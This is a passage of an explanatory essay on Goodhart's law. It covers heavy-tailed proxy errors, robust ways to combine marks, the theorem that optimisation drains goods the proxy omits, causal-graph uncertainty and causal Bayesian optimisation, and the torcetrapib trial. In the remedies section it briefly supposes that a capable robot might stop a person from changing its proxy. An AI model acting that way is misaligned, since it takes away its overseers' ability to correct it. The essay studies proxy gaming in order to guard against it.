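The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A very high score is therefore most likely to combine a fairly good policy with fairly good luck, because an extreme amount of either would be much less probable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.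 When an error is heavy-tailed, an even larger error is not much less likely than a large one. A very high score then usually comes from one extreme component, which is nearly always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

An example with convenient numbers shows how selection can then undo itself. Let a policy's true effect be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let the chance that the error exceeds x be (0.05/x)³ for any x above 0.05. The score correlates with the true effect at about 0.99. Among policies that score at least m, the average true effect is

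m / (2m − 1)

for any m of at least 1.05.

| Minimum score | Share of policies that reach it | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 4,500 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 21,000 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 710,000 | 0.56 |

Moderate selection nearly doubles the average effect, but extreme selection returns it almost to where it began. The score keeps rising throughout.

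El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify such cases by the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the expected value of the goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither raises nor lowers it. Errors that follow a power law, as in the table, produce the strong form.

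They also suggest a rough limit on selection when the errors follow a power law. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, one should select no more narrowly than the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are only a guide. In the example above, the average effect keeps improving until about the top 4%. In another case, where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins only at around the top one in four million, but there the errors are 256 times smaller than the variation in the goal.

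Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general conditions for an error X that is independent of V. Strong selection brings the expected goal back to its starting average if two things hold:

- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high value.
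- V has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

By contrast, the expected goal rises without limit if V has no upper bound and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normally distributed errors. A heavy-tailed error is also tolerable if the goal has a much heavier tail, because a very high score then usually comes from a large real benefit.

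### What averaging does to the tail

One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proposed averaging enough independent evaluations to smooth out a heavy tail, citing the central limit theorem, though they thought true independence would be very hard to achieve. The theorem mainly describes the middle of the distribution, and with any fixed number of evaluations, a single enormous error can still dominate the average.

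In the example above, averaging ten marks with independent errors would make very large errors about 100 times rarer. But their probability would still fall with the cube of their size, so strong enough selection would still bring the average effect back to 0.50. Averaging can also introduce this problem because, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed error. A school with three reliable marks whose errors are normally distributed may make its average worse by adding a fourth mark that is occasionally very wrong.

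They note that robust statistics offers better ways to combine measures. The median is a simple one. With three marks and the same errors as before, the chance that the combined score is more than half a point too high depends on the method:

| How the school combines three marks | Independent errors | One error shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
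| Lowest mark | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Errors inflate the median only if two marks are too high at once, and they inflate the lowest mark only if all three are. This gives the head teacher a reason to care about her worst mark even when she knows the causal graph. That reason disappears if the marks share their errors. The lowest mark also has a drawback when errors can be very negative, because one unlucky result can then make her reject a good policy.

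Requiring every mark to rise is not enough to give this protection. In the example, every mark rises under every policy because neither the true effects nor the errors are ever negative. A school that kept only the policies that raised every mark, and then chose the one with the highest average, would still choose the policy with the largest error.

### Errors that depend on the goal

If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high score never does worse on average than choosing at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise and acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption. For example, ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

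Once the error depends on the goal, light tails no longer guarantee success. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Policies with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other policies have no error. The score is right on average for every value of V. But a score of 5 is far easier to reach by luck than by merit, so the top scorers are mostly ordinary policies. However hard the school selects, their average effect stays below 1. (Kwa and colleagues say that it goes to 0. In fact it approaches 1, because the better of these ordinary policies need less luck.)

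El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's error is zero on average and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is lower. As selection on the proxy becomes stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to one user, whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. Their measure of the user's satisfaction is correct except that it underestimates this drift, and its correlation with true satisfaction is 0.8. Out of 100,000 settings for the algorithm, the one with the highest measured score (61,099) has a true score of only 986, while the highest true score of any setting is 56,539. They do not offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that an agent with the right causal structure can lose nearly all of the achievable true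 score by getting one number wrong.

### Goods that nobody measures

Competition for resources is a common reason for the error to depend on the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case with no randomness or measurement error. A person values L goods, and more of any good is always better. Each good has a minimum, and increasing any good uses up some of what a shared constraint allows. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases with each of J goods, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the others. The robot then improves the proxy gradually until it can go no further.

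Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every good missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If some of an omitted good remained, the robot could remove a little of it and use the freed resources to increase a good that the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy, so the state could not be final.

Suppose a school has 24 hours a week to divide between maths, reading and play. The value of each activity is the square root of its hours, and the goal is the sum of the three values. The school measures only maths and reading, and an agent maximises the sum of those two values.

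| Maths | Reading | Play | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 4.90 | 8.36 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6.32 | 8.32 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

Both measured goods rise at every step, so each change would pass a filter for joint improvement. The goal also rises at first, because the pupils had too little maths and reading. After 8 hours of each, the goal falls while the proxy keeps rising. Maximising the lower of the two measured goods, or their smooth minimum, leads to the same last row. All these rules balance maths against reading, but none rewards the agent for keeping any play. The loss of play is the kind of side effect that can outweigh gains in proxies that cause the goal.

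Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the proxy includes only two of these, optimising it eventually leaves the total across all four lower than at the start, whichever two the designers choose.

Their second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted good can fall far enough and if, for every level of the goal, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. It holds, for instance, if costs and benefits add up across goods, each good has a cost that never becomes negligible, and each further unit of a good is worth less relative to its cost, with its worth falling towards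 zero.

The loss in the hours example is limited because play cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that the three goods start at 0, their sum can never exceed 0, and each is worth −e^(−s) at level s. The goal starts at −3. If the omitted good can fall to −2, the two measured goods rise to 1 each and the goal drops to about −8. If it can fall to −6, they rise to 3 each and the goal drops to about −404.

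### Adding more goods to the proxy

The first theorem's result holds as long as the proxy omits at least one good, because the argument that optimisation drains an omitted good is the same whether the proxy includes two goods or two hundred. But measuring more goods may reduce the damage. Suppose a school has 40 hours to divide between ten activities, each worth the square root of its hours.

| Activities in the proxy | Goal if the values add up | Goal if the values multiply |
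|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 1,024 |

Measuring nine of the ten activities achieves 95% of the best result if the goal is the sum of their values, but nothing if the goal is their product, because every activity is then essential. The head teacher therefore needs to know whether the goods she has left out are essential and how low they can fall, as well as how many there are.

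### Which assumptions could fail

The theorems assume that an omitted good has no influence on the proxy. A school could break this assumption without measuring play directly, for example by recording attendance, if pupils who never play start to miss school. Even a weak signal can help. If attendance adds a quarter of the value of play to the proxy in the 24-hour example, the agent keeps about 0.7 hours of play and the goal ends at 7.68 instead of 6.93, which recovers nearly half the loss. When the goal causes the proxies, each proxy may carry some signal of the omitted good.

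The model also assumes that raising one good never makes another easier to provide, but many goods do support one another. If pupils have 16 hours to divide between study and sleep, and their test score is the product of the two, an agent that maximises only the score will give them 8 hours of sleep. If they need 9 hours to stay healthy, they will still get only 8, because the agent protects sleep only as far as it improves the score.

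A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected more broadly that the model rules out gains in efficiency and deals that benefit everyone. In the commenter's example, a person who moves from the floor to a bed sleeps better and gives up nothing. This overstates the restriction, because the model allows the world to start with unused resources, which let the robot raise every good at once. The objection is stronger against using the theorem to predict the effects of modest optimisation, because the theorem describes the end of the process, when the robot has used up the spare resources. Another commenter thought the real weakness was the assumption that more of every good is always better.

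The proxy must also always reward more of each measured good. If the school instead sets targets of 8 hours each for maths and reading and gives no credit for more, the agent has no reason to take the remaining 8 hours from play. This works only if somebody sets the targets well.

### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first suggest stopping the robot from changing the omitted goods. If these stay fixed and the proxy values the measured goods correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal. But this can leave little room for improvement. With play fixed at 16 hours, a school that already spends 4 hours each on maths and reading cannot improve. They also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of goods.

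Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This fails in the worst case, where the robot destroys a lot of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the person should switch it off immediately. This remedy therefore requires an efficient robot, meaning one that reduces an omitted good only to raise a measured one. The person should then include in the proxy the goods with the highest sensitivity, which is the benefit of a little more of a good divided by its cost. For a small enough change, any gain in this proxy also improves the goal. The person updates the choice of goods as the sensitivities change, and the robot must move slowly enough for the person to keep up.

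In the 24-hour example, maths and reading start with the highest sensitivities, so the school includes them and leaves out play. At 8 hours each, all three sensitivities are equal and the school stops, which is the best possible outcome here. The school can also get stuck before reaching the best outcome, for example if there are four activities with 4, 4, 4 and 16 hours and the proxy can include only two. Moving hours from the fourth activity to the others would help, but an agent scored on two of the neglected activities might take hours from the third neglected activity instead, so the guarantee no longer applies.

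Combining the remedies avoids this. At each step, the person includes only the most and least sensitive goods in the proxy and holds the others fixed. The robot then moves resources from the least sensitive good to the most sensitive one. If the person updates the proxy often enough, this process converges to the best possible state. The result assumes that each extra unit of a good adds less benefit than the last and requires at least as many resources.

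These remedies require a lot of knowledge. To choose the goods with the highest sensitivity, the person must know how much every good matters at its present level, including those the proxy omits. An agent that cannot observe its goal may not have this information. The person must also remain able to change the proxy, which a capable robot might prevent.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* groups itself with work on limiting how hard an agent optimises. In the 24-hour example, a limit that stopped the agent at the third row would give the best result. However, the proxy rises both before and after that row, so the agent cannot tell where to stop from its measured goods alone.

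## Choosing an action when the causal graph is unknown

The head teacher often has to choose a policy before she knows how her proxies are connected to pupils' understanding. She could give each possible causal graph a probability and choose the policy with the best average result. She could instead choose the policy whose worst result across the graphs is best. Or she could run an experiment before choosing. A small example is enough to compare these three options.

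Let M1 be weekly hours of homework and M2 weekly hours in class. The school can spend its budget on homework, class time or both. In graph 1 (60% probability), only homework causes understanding. In graph 2 (40% probability), only class time does. Spending the whole budget on the right proxy raises understanding by 10 points, and spending it on the wrong one achieves nothing. Splitting the budget raises understanding by 7 points under either graph.

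| Policy | Graph 1 (60%) | Graph 2 (40%) | Expected change in V | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise M1 alone | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Raise M2 alone | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Raise both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

### Averages and worst cases

Raising both proxies gives the best average and the best worst case. Its average is best only because it yields 7 points, while the school can expect 6 from homework alone. The 7 points depend on diminishing returns, as in the earlier square-root example. If returns did not diminish, splitting would yield 5 points and the school should spend everything on homework.

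The threshold is the same as in the paperclip and staple case, and here it equals 10 × max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of graph 1. It doesn't matter whether the hypotheses are about causes or values, so uncertainty about causes gives the agent no special reason to act on all the possible causes.

A rule that guards against the worst graph is much easier to satisfy. It selects the joint action even if that action yields only 1 point, because each of the other policies might achieve nothing. The school would then give up 5 points of expected understanding for a guarantee of 1. The rule becomes stricter if the head teacher may toss a coin to choose between homework and class time, because the joint action then has to yield more than the 5 points expected from the coin toss under either graph.

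### A third graph

Suppose there is a 10% chance that neither proxy matters. In this third graph, pupils can cope with either more homework or a longer school day, but both together exhaust them and lower understanding by 30 points. The other two graphs stay in the same ratio, so their probabilities fall to 54% and 36%.

| Policy | Graph 1 (54%) | Graph 2 (36%) | Graph 3 (10%) | Expected change in V | Worst case |
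|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise M1 alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Raise M2 alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Raise both | 7 | 7 | −30 | 3.3 | −30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint action now has an expected value of 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 30 = 3.3, the lowest of the three active policies, and the worst possible outcome of any policy. A rule that requires both proxies to rise would still select it, because it raises homework and class time by the same amounts under every graph. The school would lose 2.1 points of expected understanding by following that rule instead of choosing the policy with the highest expected value.

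Even a small probability of the third graph can change the decision. If its probability is q, the joint action has an expected value of 7 − 37q and homework alone has 6 − 6q, so homework alone is better once q exceeds 1/31, or about 3.2%. With q fixed at 10%, homework alone is better if the side effect is larger than 9 points. Even if graphs 1 and 2 were equally likely, acting on one proxy alone would be worth 4.5 points, still more than the joint action's 3.3.

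The worst-case rule is more abrupt because it excludes the joint action whenever graph 3 is on the list, however unlikely that graph is. It then ranks raising homework and doing nothing equally, since both have a worst case of zero. The choice therefore depends heavily on which graphs someone thought to include, which can make an agent too willing or too reluctant to act on every proxy at once.

An agent that distrusts its probabilities but doesn't want to ignore them can use a range for each probability instead of a single value. Suppose the head teacher believes only that graph 3 has a probability between 0 and 10%. The expected value of the joint action then lies between 3.3 and 7, and that of homework alone between 5.4 and 6. If she wants the action with the higher worst-case expected value, she should choose homework alone.

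### What an experiment is worth

Under either of the first two graphs, a perfect test would tell the school which proxy to raise, and the school would gain 10 points. Without the test it can expect 7 from the joint action, so the test is worth up to 3 points. If the joint action were not available, the test would be worth 4. A good joint action therefore makes information about the graph less valuable, because the school loses less by acting without it.

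An imperfect test is worth less. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 1 point, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth about 0.4. Below about 61%, the test is worth nothing, because the school would choose the joint action whatever the result.

With the third graph included, a test that perfectly distinguishes the first two graphs is worth slightly more, at 3.6 points, even if it gives a random answer when graph 3 is true. After either answer, the school would raise only one proxy, and raising only one does no harm under graph 3.

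The simplest test is to raise one proxy in a few classes and measure understanding. If the school raises only homework, understanding rises by 10 points under graph 1 and stays the same under graph 2, so one clear result identifies the graph. If the school raises both proxies, understanding rises by 7 points under either graph. The policy looks successful, but the head teacher's probabilities remain at 60% and 40%, and she still doesn't know which half of the budget had no effect.

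A joint trial can detect graph 3 only by causing the harm. If the school tries homework alone and sees no effect, the probability of graph 2 rises to 36/46, or 78%, and that of graph 3 becomes 22%. Class time alone is then worth 7.8 points on average, while the joint action is worth about −1. Under graph 3, however, separate trials would show that neither proxy helps, but not that the combination does harm. A school that wants to use the combination should therefore include a group of classes that receives both, which is Manheim's point about testing every combination of factors.

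Experiments are more useful when the decision recurs. Suppose the school chooses a policy each term and measures understanding at the end. Raising both proxies for two terms yields 14 points. Raising only homework in the first term yields an expected 6 points and shows the school which proxy works. It can then raise that proxy in the second term and gain 10, for a total of 16. Raising both is better for a single term, but a school that can learn from the first term should start with one proxy.

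All of this assumes that the school can measure understanding in the trial. If it records only hours, a homework trial raises M1 and does not change M2 under all three graphs, so the head teacher cannot tell which graph is correct. Sometimes a proxy can partly replace the goal as the thing measured. On a graph where homework causes understanding and understanding causes exam marks, she could set more homework and see whether marks rise. But she would have to rule out other ways for homework to raise marks, such as practice on the same questions.

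### Bounding effects across graphs

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, wanted to know which genes affect a bacterium's production of vitamin B2, but they had only measured the genes' activity, not altered it. Their method finds all the causal graphs that fit the correlations in the data and calculates each variable's effect under each graph.

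To find the effect of a variable X on the target under a given graph, the method regresses the target on X and the direct causes of X. The coefficient on X is its effect. If the graph has an arrow from the target to X, the effect is zero. Regressing the target on all the variables at once can give a very different answer. In one of Maathuis and colleagues' examples, X2 has a coefficient of 2 in that regression, the largest of the three variables' coefficients. But raising X2 by one unit also raises two other variables by 0.8 each, and each of those increases lowers the target by 0.8. The total effect of X2 is therefore 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest total effect of the three.

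Suppose the school once paid for a thorough assessment of understanding in a sample of pupils. Understanding correlated at 0.8 with the exam mark, M1, and at 0.5 with the homework mark, M2. As before, the two marks were uncorrelated among pupils with equal understanding, so three graphs fit. Raising the marks themselves by one standard deviation has the following effects on understanding, also measured in standard deviations.

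| Graph | Raise M1 | Raise M2 | Raise both |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 → V → M2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| M2 → V → M1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M1 ← V → M2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(For the first two rows, we can think of M1 and M2 as the exam preparation and homework that the marks record.)

If every graph gives a positive effect, the agent knows the direction of the effect without knowing the graph. The smallest absolute effect across the graphs is a lower bound on the size of the true effect. Here the bound is zero for both marks, so the data do not guarantee that raising either or both would help. Still, raising both is at least as good as raising only one under every graph. This assumes the second increase is free, unlike in the earlier example, where the school had to divide its budget.

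For this guarantee, Maathuis and colleagues assume that the variables follow a joint normal distribution, that no hidden variable affects more than one of the recorded variables, and that every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out. The bounds also cover only the effects of changing the proxies themselves, so they leave out the harm if a policy exhausts pupils by some other route, as in graph 3.

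The effects of joint actions are harder to bound than those of single actions. Raising the exam mark alone has an effect between 0 and 0.8, and raising the homework mark alone has an effect between 0 and 0.5. Adding the upper limits suggests that raising both might achieve 1.3, but no single graph allows more than 0.8. An agent therefore needs to know which effects belong to the same graph. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) extends the method to actions on several variables and finds that the quick procedure for single variables no longer gives results equivalent to the full calculation. In the rare cases where the full calculation would take too long, it recommends a shortcut that may include some impossible effects.

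The possible graphs can imply very different effects. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) gives an example in which an agent acts on two variables, whose effects on the target could be 2 and 1, 3 and 0, 0 and 2, or 0 and 0, depending on the graph. So both variables may matter, or only the first, only the second, or neither. Raising both by one unit would add 3, 3, 2 or 0 to the target, respectively.

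To average the possible effects instead of bounding them, an agent also needs to know how many graphs give each effect. Maathuis and colleagues' fast procedure doesn't provide these counts, and *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) notes that they aren't needed for bounds alone. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example in which one effect appears in 6 of 10 possible graphs, and develops efficient counting methods.

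A count of 6 out of 10 corresponds to a probability of 60% only if the agent considers all ten graphs equally likely. In the school's case, equal weights would give expected effects of 0.27 for the exam mark, 0.17 for the homework mark and 0.43 for both. The data fit all three graphs equally well, so they cannot justify these weights. The head teacher has to base her weights on something else, such as what she knows about teaching.

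### Learning the graph while optimising

An agent that can act repeatedly can learn about the graph while improving the outcome. Bayesian optimisation is a method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or resources. It builds a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the available settings and uses the model to choose the next trial. Causal Bayesian optimisation adds a causal graph, which the agent uses to identify the variables worth setting. According to the survey *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, an agent without the graph must divide a limited number of trials between improving the outcome and working out the structure.

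Durand, Annadani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Causal Graphs*, simplify the problem by learning only the target's direct causes. Their algorithm assigns a probability to each set of variables that might be the direct causes, and predicts the result of an action by averaging over these sets, just as the head teacher averaged over graphs 1 and 2. It also tracks how much the predictions differ. The predictions for homework alone are 10 and 0, which gives a standard deviation of 4.9 points, while the predictions for the joint action are the same under both graphs.

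The next trial is usually the one with the greatest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which it will beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the school has already raised both proxies and gained 7 points. Raising homework alone has a 60% chance of beating this by 3 points, so its expected improvement is 1.8. Expected improvement is 1.2 for raising class time alone and zero for raising both again. The algorithm would try homework next, even though its average gain of 6 points is below the 7 already achieved. Standard versions also divide the expected improvement by the cost of the trial.

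Durand and colleagues tested their algorithm on randomly generated graphs with 10 to 100 variables, starting from 200 observations and two interventions. Within 50 trials, it reached the same best value as an algorithm given the graph. In a separate test on three benchmark problems, its average result over the whole run was worse than that of the algorithm given the graph, because it tried some poor actions while still learning.

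These results assume that the agent can set the direct causes of the target, that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes, and that the target does not affect any of the other variables. The last assumption suits hours of homework and class time, but it rules out the school's original graph, in which understanding causes both marks. An algorithm that relies on this assumption therefore cannot identify proxies that are only effects of the goal.

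*Graph Agnostic Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Mukherjee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that starts by treating every graph without cycles as equally likely and gradually discards those that fit the results badly. At each step it takes the action that could produce the highest outcome under any remaining graph, so it relies on the most favourable graph rather than guarding against the worst one.

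In the school, the best possible outcome is 10 points for either proxy alone and 7 for the joint action, so the algorithm would try one proxy first. If that achieved nothing, it would rule out graph 1 and try the other. Optimism thus leads it to the more informative experiments. It would also avoid the 30-point loss in graph 3, but only because the joint action has a lower best possible outcome. If the joint action could yield 12 points under graph 2, the algorithm would try it first and risk exhausting the pupils.

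In simulations, including one of HIV treatment, Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm performed nearly as well after about 100 rounds as one that knew the graph. They also gave the known-graph algorithm some incorrect graphs. Extra arrows slowed it down, because it had more possibilities to consider. Missing arrows led to poor results, because the true relationship was no longer among those it could learn, which is a failure of realizability. These results suggest that a designer who is unsure about an arrow should include it. The evidence is limited, since they ran each experiment only five times and left a theoretical analysis of the algorithm's losses to future work.

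Mukherjee and colleagues argue against trying to learn the whole graph first, because some of its details will not affect the choice of action. *AgentCBO* (2026) similarly treats the graph as an input that determines the optimiser's candidate interventions and its initial estimates of their effects. If two graphs lead to the same candidates and the same estimates, a test that distinguishes the graphs does not help the optimiser. In the school, a test is also unhelpful if the joint action would remain the best choice whatever the result.

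### Hidden causes and acting on everything

Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, show that setting every variable, rather than only a few, can make the best outcome unreachable. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. In their version, each action sets some of the variables in a causal graph, or none.

One of their examples translates easily to a school. Half the pupils tire quickly, which the head teacher cannot see but a good class teacher can. These pupils pass only with light homework, and the others pass only with heavy homework. If the school lets the class teacher set the homework, every pupil gets the right amount and passes. If the school sets one amount for everyone, half fail whichever amount it chooses. Tiredness is a hidden confounder because it affects both the homework and the result.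 Setting one amount for everyone removes the useful link between a pupil's tiredness and the homework they get.

Lee and Bareinboim also simulated a graph in which Z affects X, X affects the reward, and a hidden variable affects both X and the reward. The best action was to set Z and let X vary. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

| Strategy | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Chance of choosing the best action |
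|---|---|---|
| Set only combinations that could be best | 16.1 | 98.7% |
| Try every combination | 42.9 | 93.3% |
| Set all variables at once | 272.1 | 0% |

If the best action leaves some variables alone, an agent that always sets every variable will never find it, however much experience it gets. An agent that tries every combination will eventually find it, but wastes many rounds. If no hidden variable affects both the reward and its causes, setting all the direct causes is the best policy. In a simulation of this kind, an agent that set everything found a best action, though it learned more slowly.

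These results concern strict interventions, which impose the same values on everyone. A soft intervention, such as giving every pupil 20 minutes more homework than the teacher would have set, raises the proxy and keeps the teacher's adjustments. So a hidden confounder is a reason to be wary of strict joint interventions, but not to reject every joint improvement. Lee and Bareinboim also assume that the agent knows the graph, although they suggest that it could use its early actions to learn the graph.

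### Several targets, and a goal that stays hidden

The methods so far optimise a single target. Bhatija, Zuercher and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bayesian Optimization*, extend the approach to several targets. Their algorithm searches for every action that is Pareto-optimal across the targets. In their medical example, the aim is to reduce both a patient's use of statins and the level of a protein linked to prostate disease. The algorithm requires the causal graph, but not the strength of each effect, and uses measurements of every target after each action.

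When there are no hidden confounders, an agent that sets every variable can also find good trade-offs, but it finds fewer of them for the same number of interventions. In a simulation with a hidden confounder, Bhatija and colleagues used the graph to narrow 16 possible combinations of variables to two. Their algorithm found the best trade-offs by setting two of the four variables, while a standard algorithm that set all four missed them. One of the extra variables had been responding to the hidden confounder in a way that improved the outcome, and setting it removed that benefit.

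Applying this method to the school's proxies, with homework and class time as the targets, wouldn't settle the choice. Raising homework alone gives the most homework, raising class time alone gives the most class time, and splitting the budget gives some of each. None of these options is better than another on both proxies, so all three are Pareto-optimal. An hour of homework matters to the school only if it helps pupils understand, whereas a statin dose matters to the patient in its own right. The school therefore still needs a view about which proxy causes understanding.

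The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Causal graph | Target observed? | Treatment of rival graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maathuis and colleagues | Unknown | Yes, in past data | Calculates the effect under every graph that fits |
| Durand and colleagues | Unknown | Yes, after each action | Averages over possible direct causes |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Unknown | Yes, after each action | Acts on the most optimistic plausible graph |
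| Lee and Bareinboim | Known | Yes, after each action | None needed |
| Bhatija and colleagues | Known | Yes, all targets after each action | None needed |

None of these methods handles an unknown graph, several proxies and an unobserved goal together. These problems are harder to solve together than separately because the algorithms that learn the graph do so largely from the target's responses. If we removed understanding from the school's records, Durand and colleagues' algorithm would have no results for updating its probabilities, and Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm could not learn which variables affect understanding.

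The most direct remedy is to measure the goal occasionally, even if it is too expensive to measure every time. The school could raise homework in a few classes, pay for a thorough assessment of those pupils and then choose a policy for everyone. In the two-graph example, this is worthwhile if the trial and assessment together cost less than the equivalent of 3 points of understanding. If the school can never measure understanding, it has to rely on its initial probabilities. It should then raise both proxies if it is confident the combination has no serious side effect, and raise only homework if it thinks the chance of a 30-point loss is above about 3%.

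## Drugs that improved several markers at once

A doctor who prescribes a drug because it improves a blood test is using the test as a proxy for the patient's health. Medical researchers sometimes measure health more directly in outcome trials, where they randomly assign thousands of patients to a drug or a placebo and count heart attacks and deaths over several years. They also record blood tests and other proxies, called markers, so we can check whether drugs that improved several markers also helped patients.

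The best-known failure involved a single marker, ventricular arrhythmias. These are irregular beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people who have them are more likely to die of heart disease. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a drug that was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. Doctors usually cite the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The episode is a real case of the surrogate paradox, which can arise from a side effect, from confounding or from a drug that improves the marker in the wrong patients.

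The earlier case involved only one marker, so nobody could have noticed a conflict between markers. A later class of heart drugs is a better test of joint improvement because these drugs mostly improved two markers at once.

### Torcetrapib

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Heart disease is more common in people with high LDL cholesterol and less common in people with high HDL cholesterol. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles, so a drug that blocks CETP tends to raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol.

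A CETP inhibitor can improve both markers by blocking one transfer, whether or not it helps the patient, so the two improvements are not independent evidence that the drug works. In the school example, by contrast, each extra mark that rose made real teaching much more likely, but only because most manipulations affected one mark at a time.

Torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), the trial enrolled 15,067 patients with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Patients first took atorvastatin, a statin, if they needed it to bring their LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dl. The investigators then gave all of them atorvastatin, along with torcetrapib for 7,533 patients and a placebo for the other 7,534.

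After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 34.2 mg/dl with torcetrapib and 0.5 with placebo. LDL cholesterol had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib and risen by 0.9 with placebo. The investigators planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but they stopped after a median of 550 days because the torcetrapib group was doing worse. Major cardiovascular events affected 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of those on placebo. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it, was 1.25 for these events and 1.58 for death from any cause.

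The investigators first suspected a side effect. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, rose by 5.4 mm Hg with torcetrapib and 0.9 with placebo. The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. But contrary to what the investigators expected, more deaths occurred proportionally among patients whose blood pressure rose less. Of those with a rise of 2.5 mm Hg or less, 1.5% died, compared with 0.9% of those with a larger rise.

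This is weak evidence against blood pressure as the explanation. Patients were grouped by how their bodies responded after treatment began, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a patient with a failing heart might have had both a smaller rise in pressure and a higher risk of death.

In a commentary on the trial, Rader (2007) thought the side effects had probably played an important part in the harm. Aldosterone can damage blood vessels directly as well as by raising blood pressure, and deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in blood salts. That comparison has the same weakness as the one for blood pressure. Later CETP inhibitors provide better evidence, since they did not raise aldosterone as torcetrapib did and did not increase cardiovascular events. A side effect is the most likely explanation, but the trial didn't establish which one, and its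 investigators could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

We can roughly estimate the harm from torcetrapib's other effects. Statin trials suggest that lowering LDL cholesterol by about 29 mg/dl prevents around 15% of major coronary events. On the same scale, torcetrapib's advantage of 22 mg/dl should have prevented about 12%. If it did, the drug's other effects must have multiplied the event rate by about 1.25 / 0.88, or 1.4. If the fall in LDL prevented no events, the other effects multiplied the rate by 1.25.

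A filter that checked only HDL and LDL would have accepted torcetrapib, but one that also required blood pressure not to rise would have rejected it. A filter that included images of the arteries would have rejected it too, because the ILLUSTRATE trial found that the drug did not slow the build-up of plaque. These two extra markers would have helped because they responded to something that the cholesterol tests did not detect.

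### Evacetrapib

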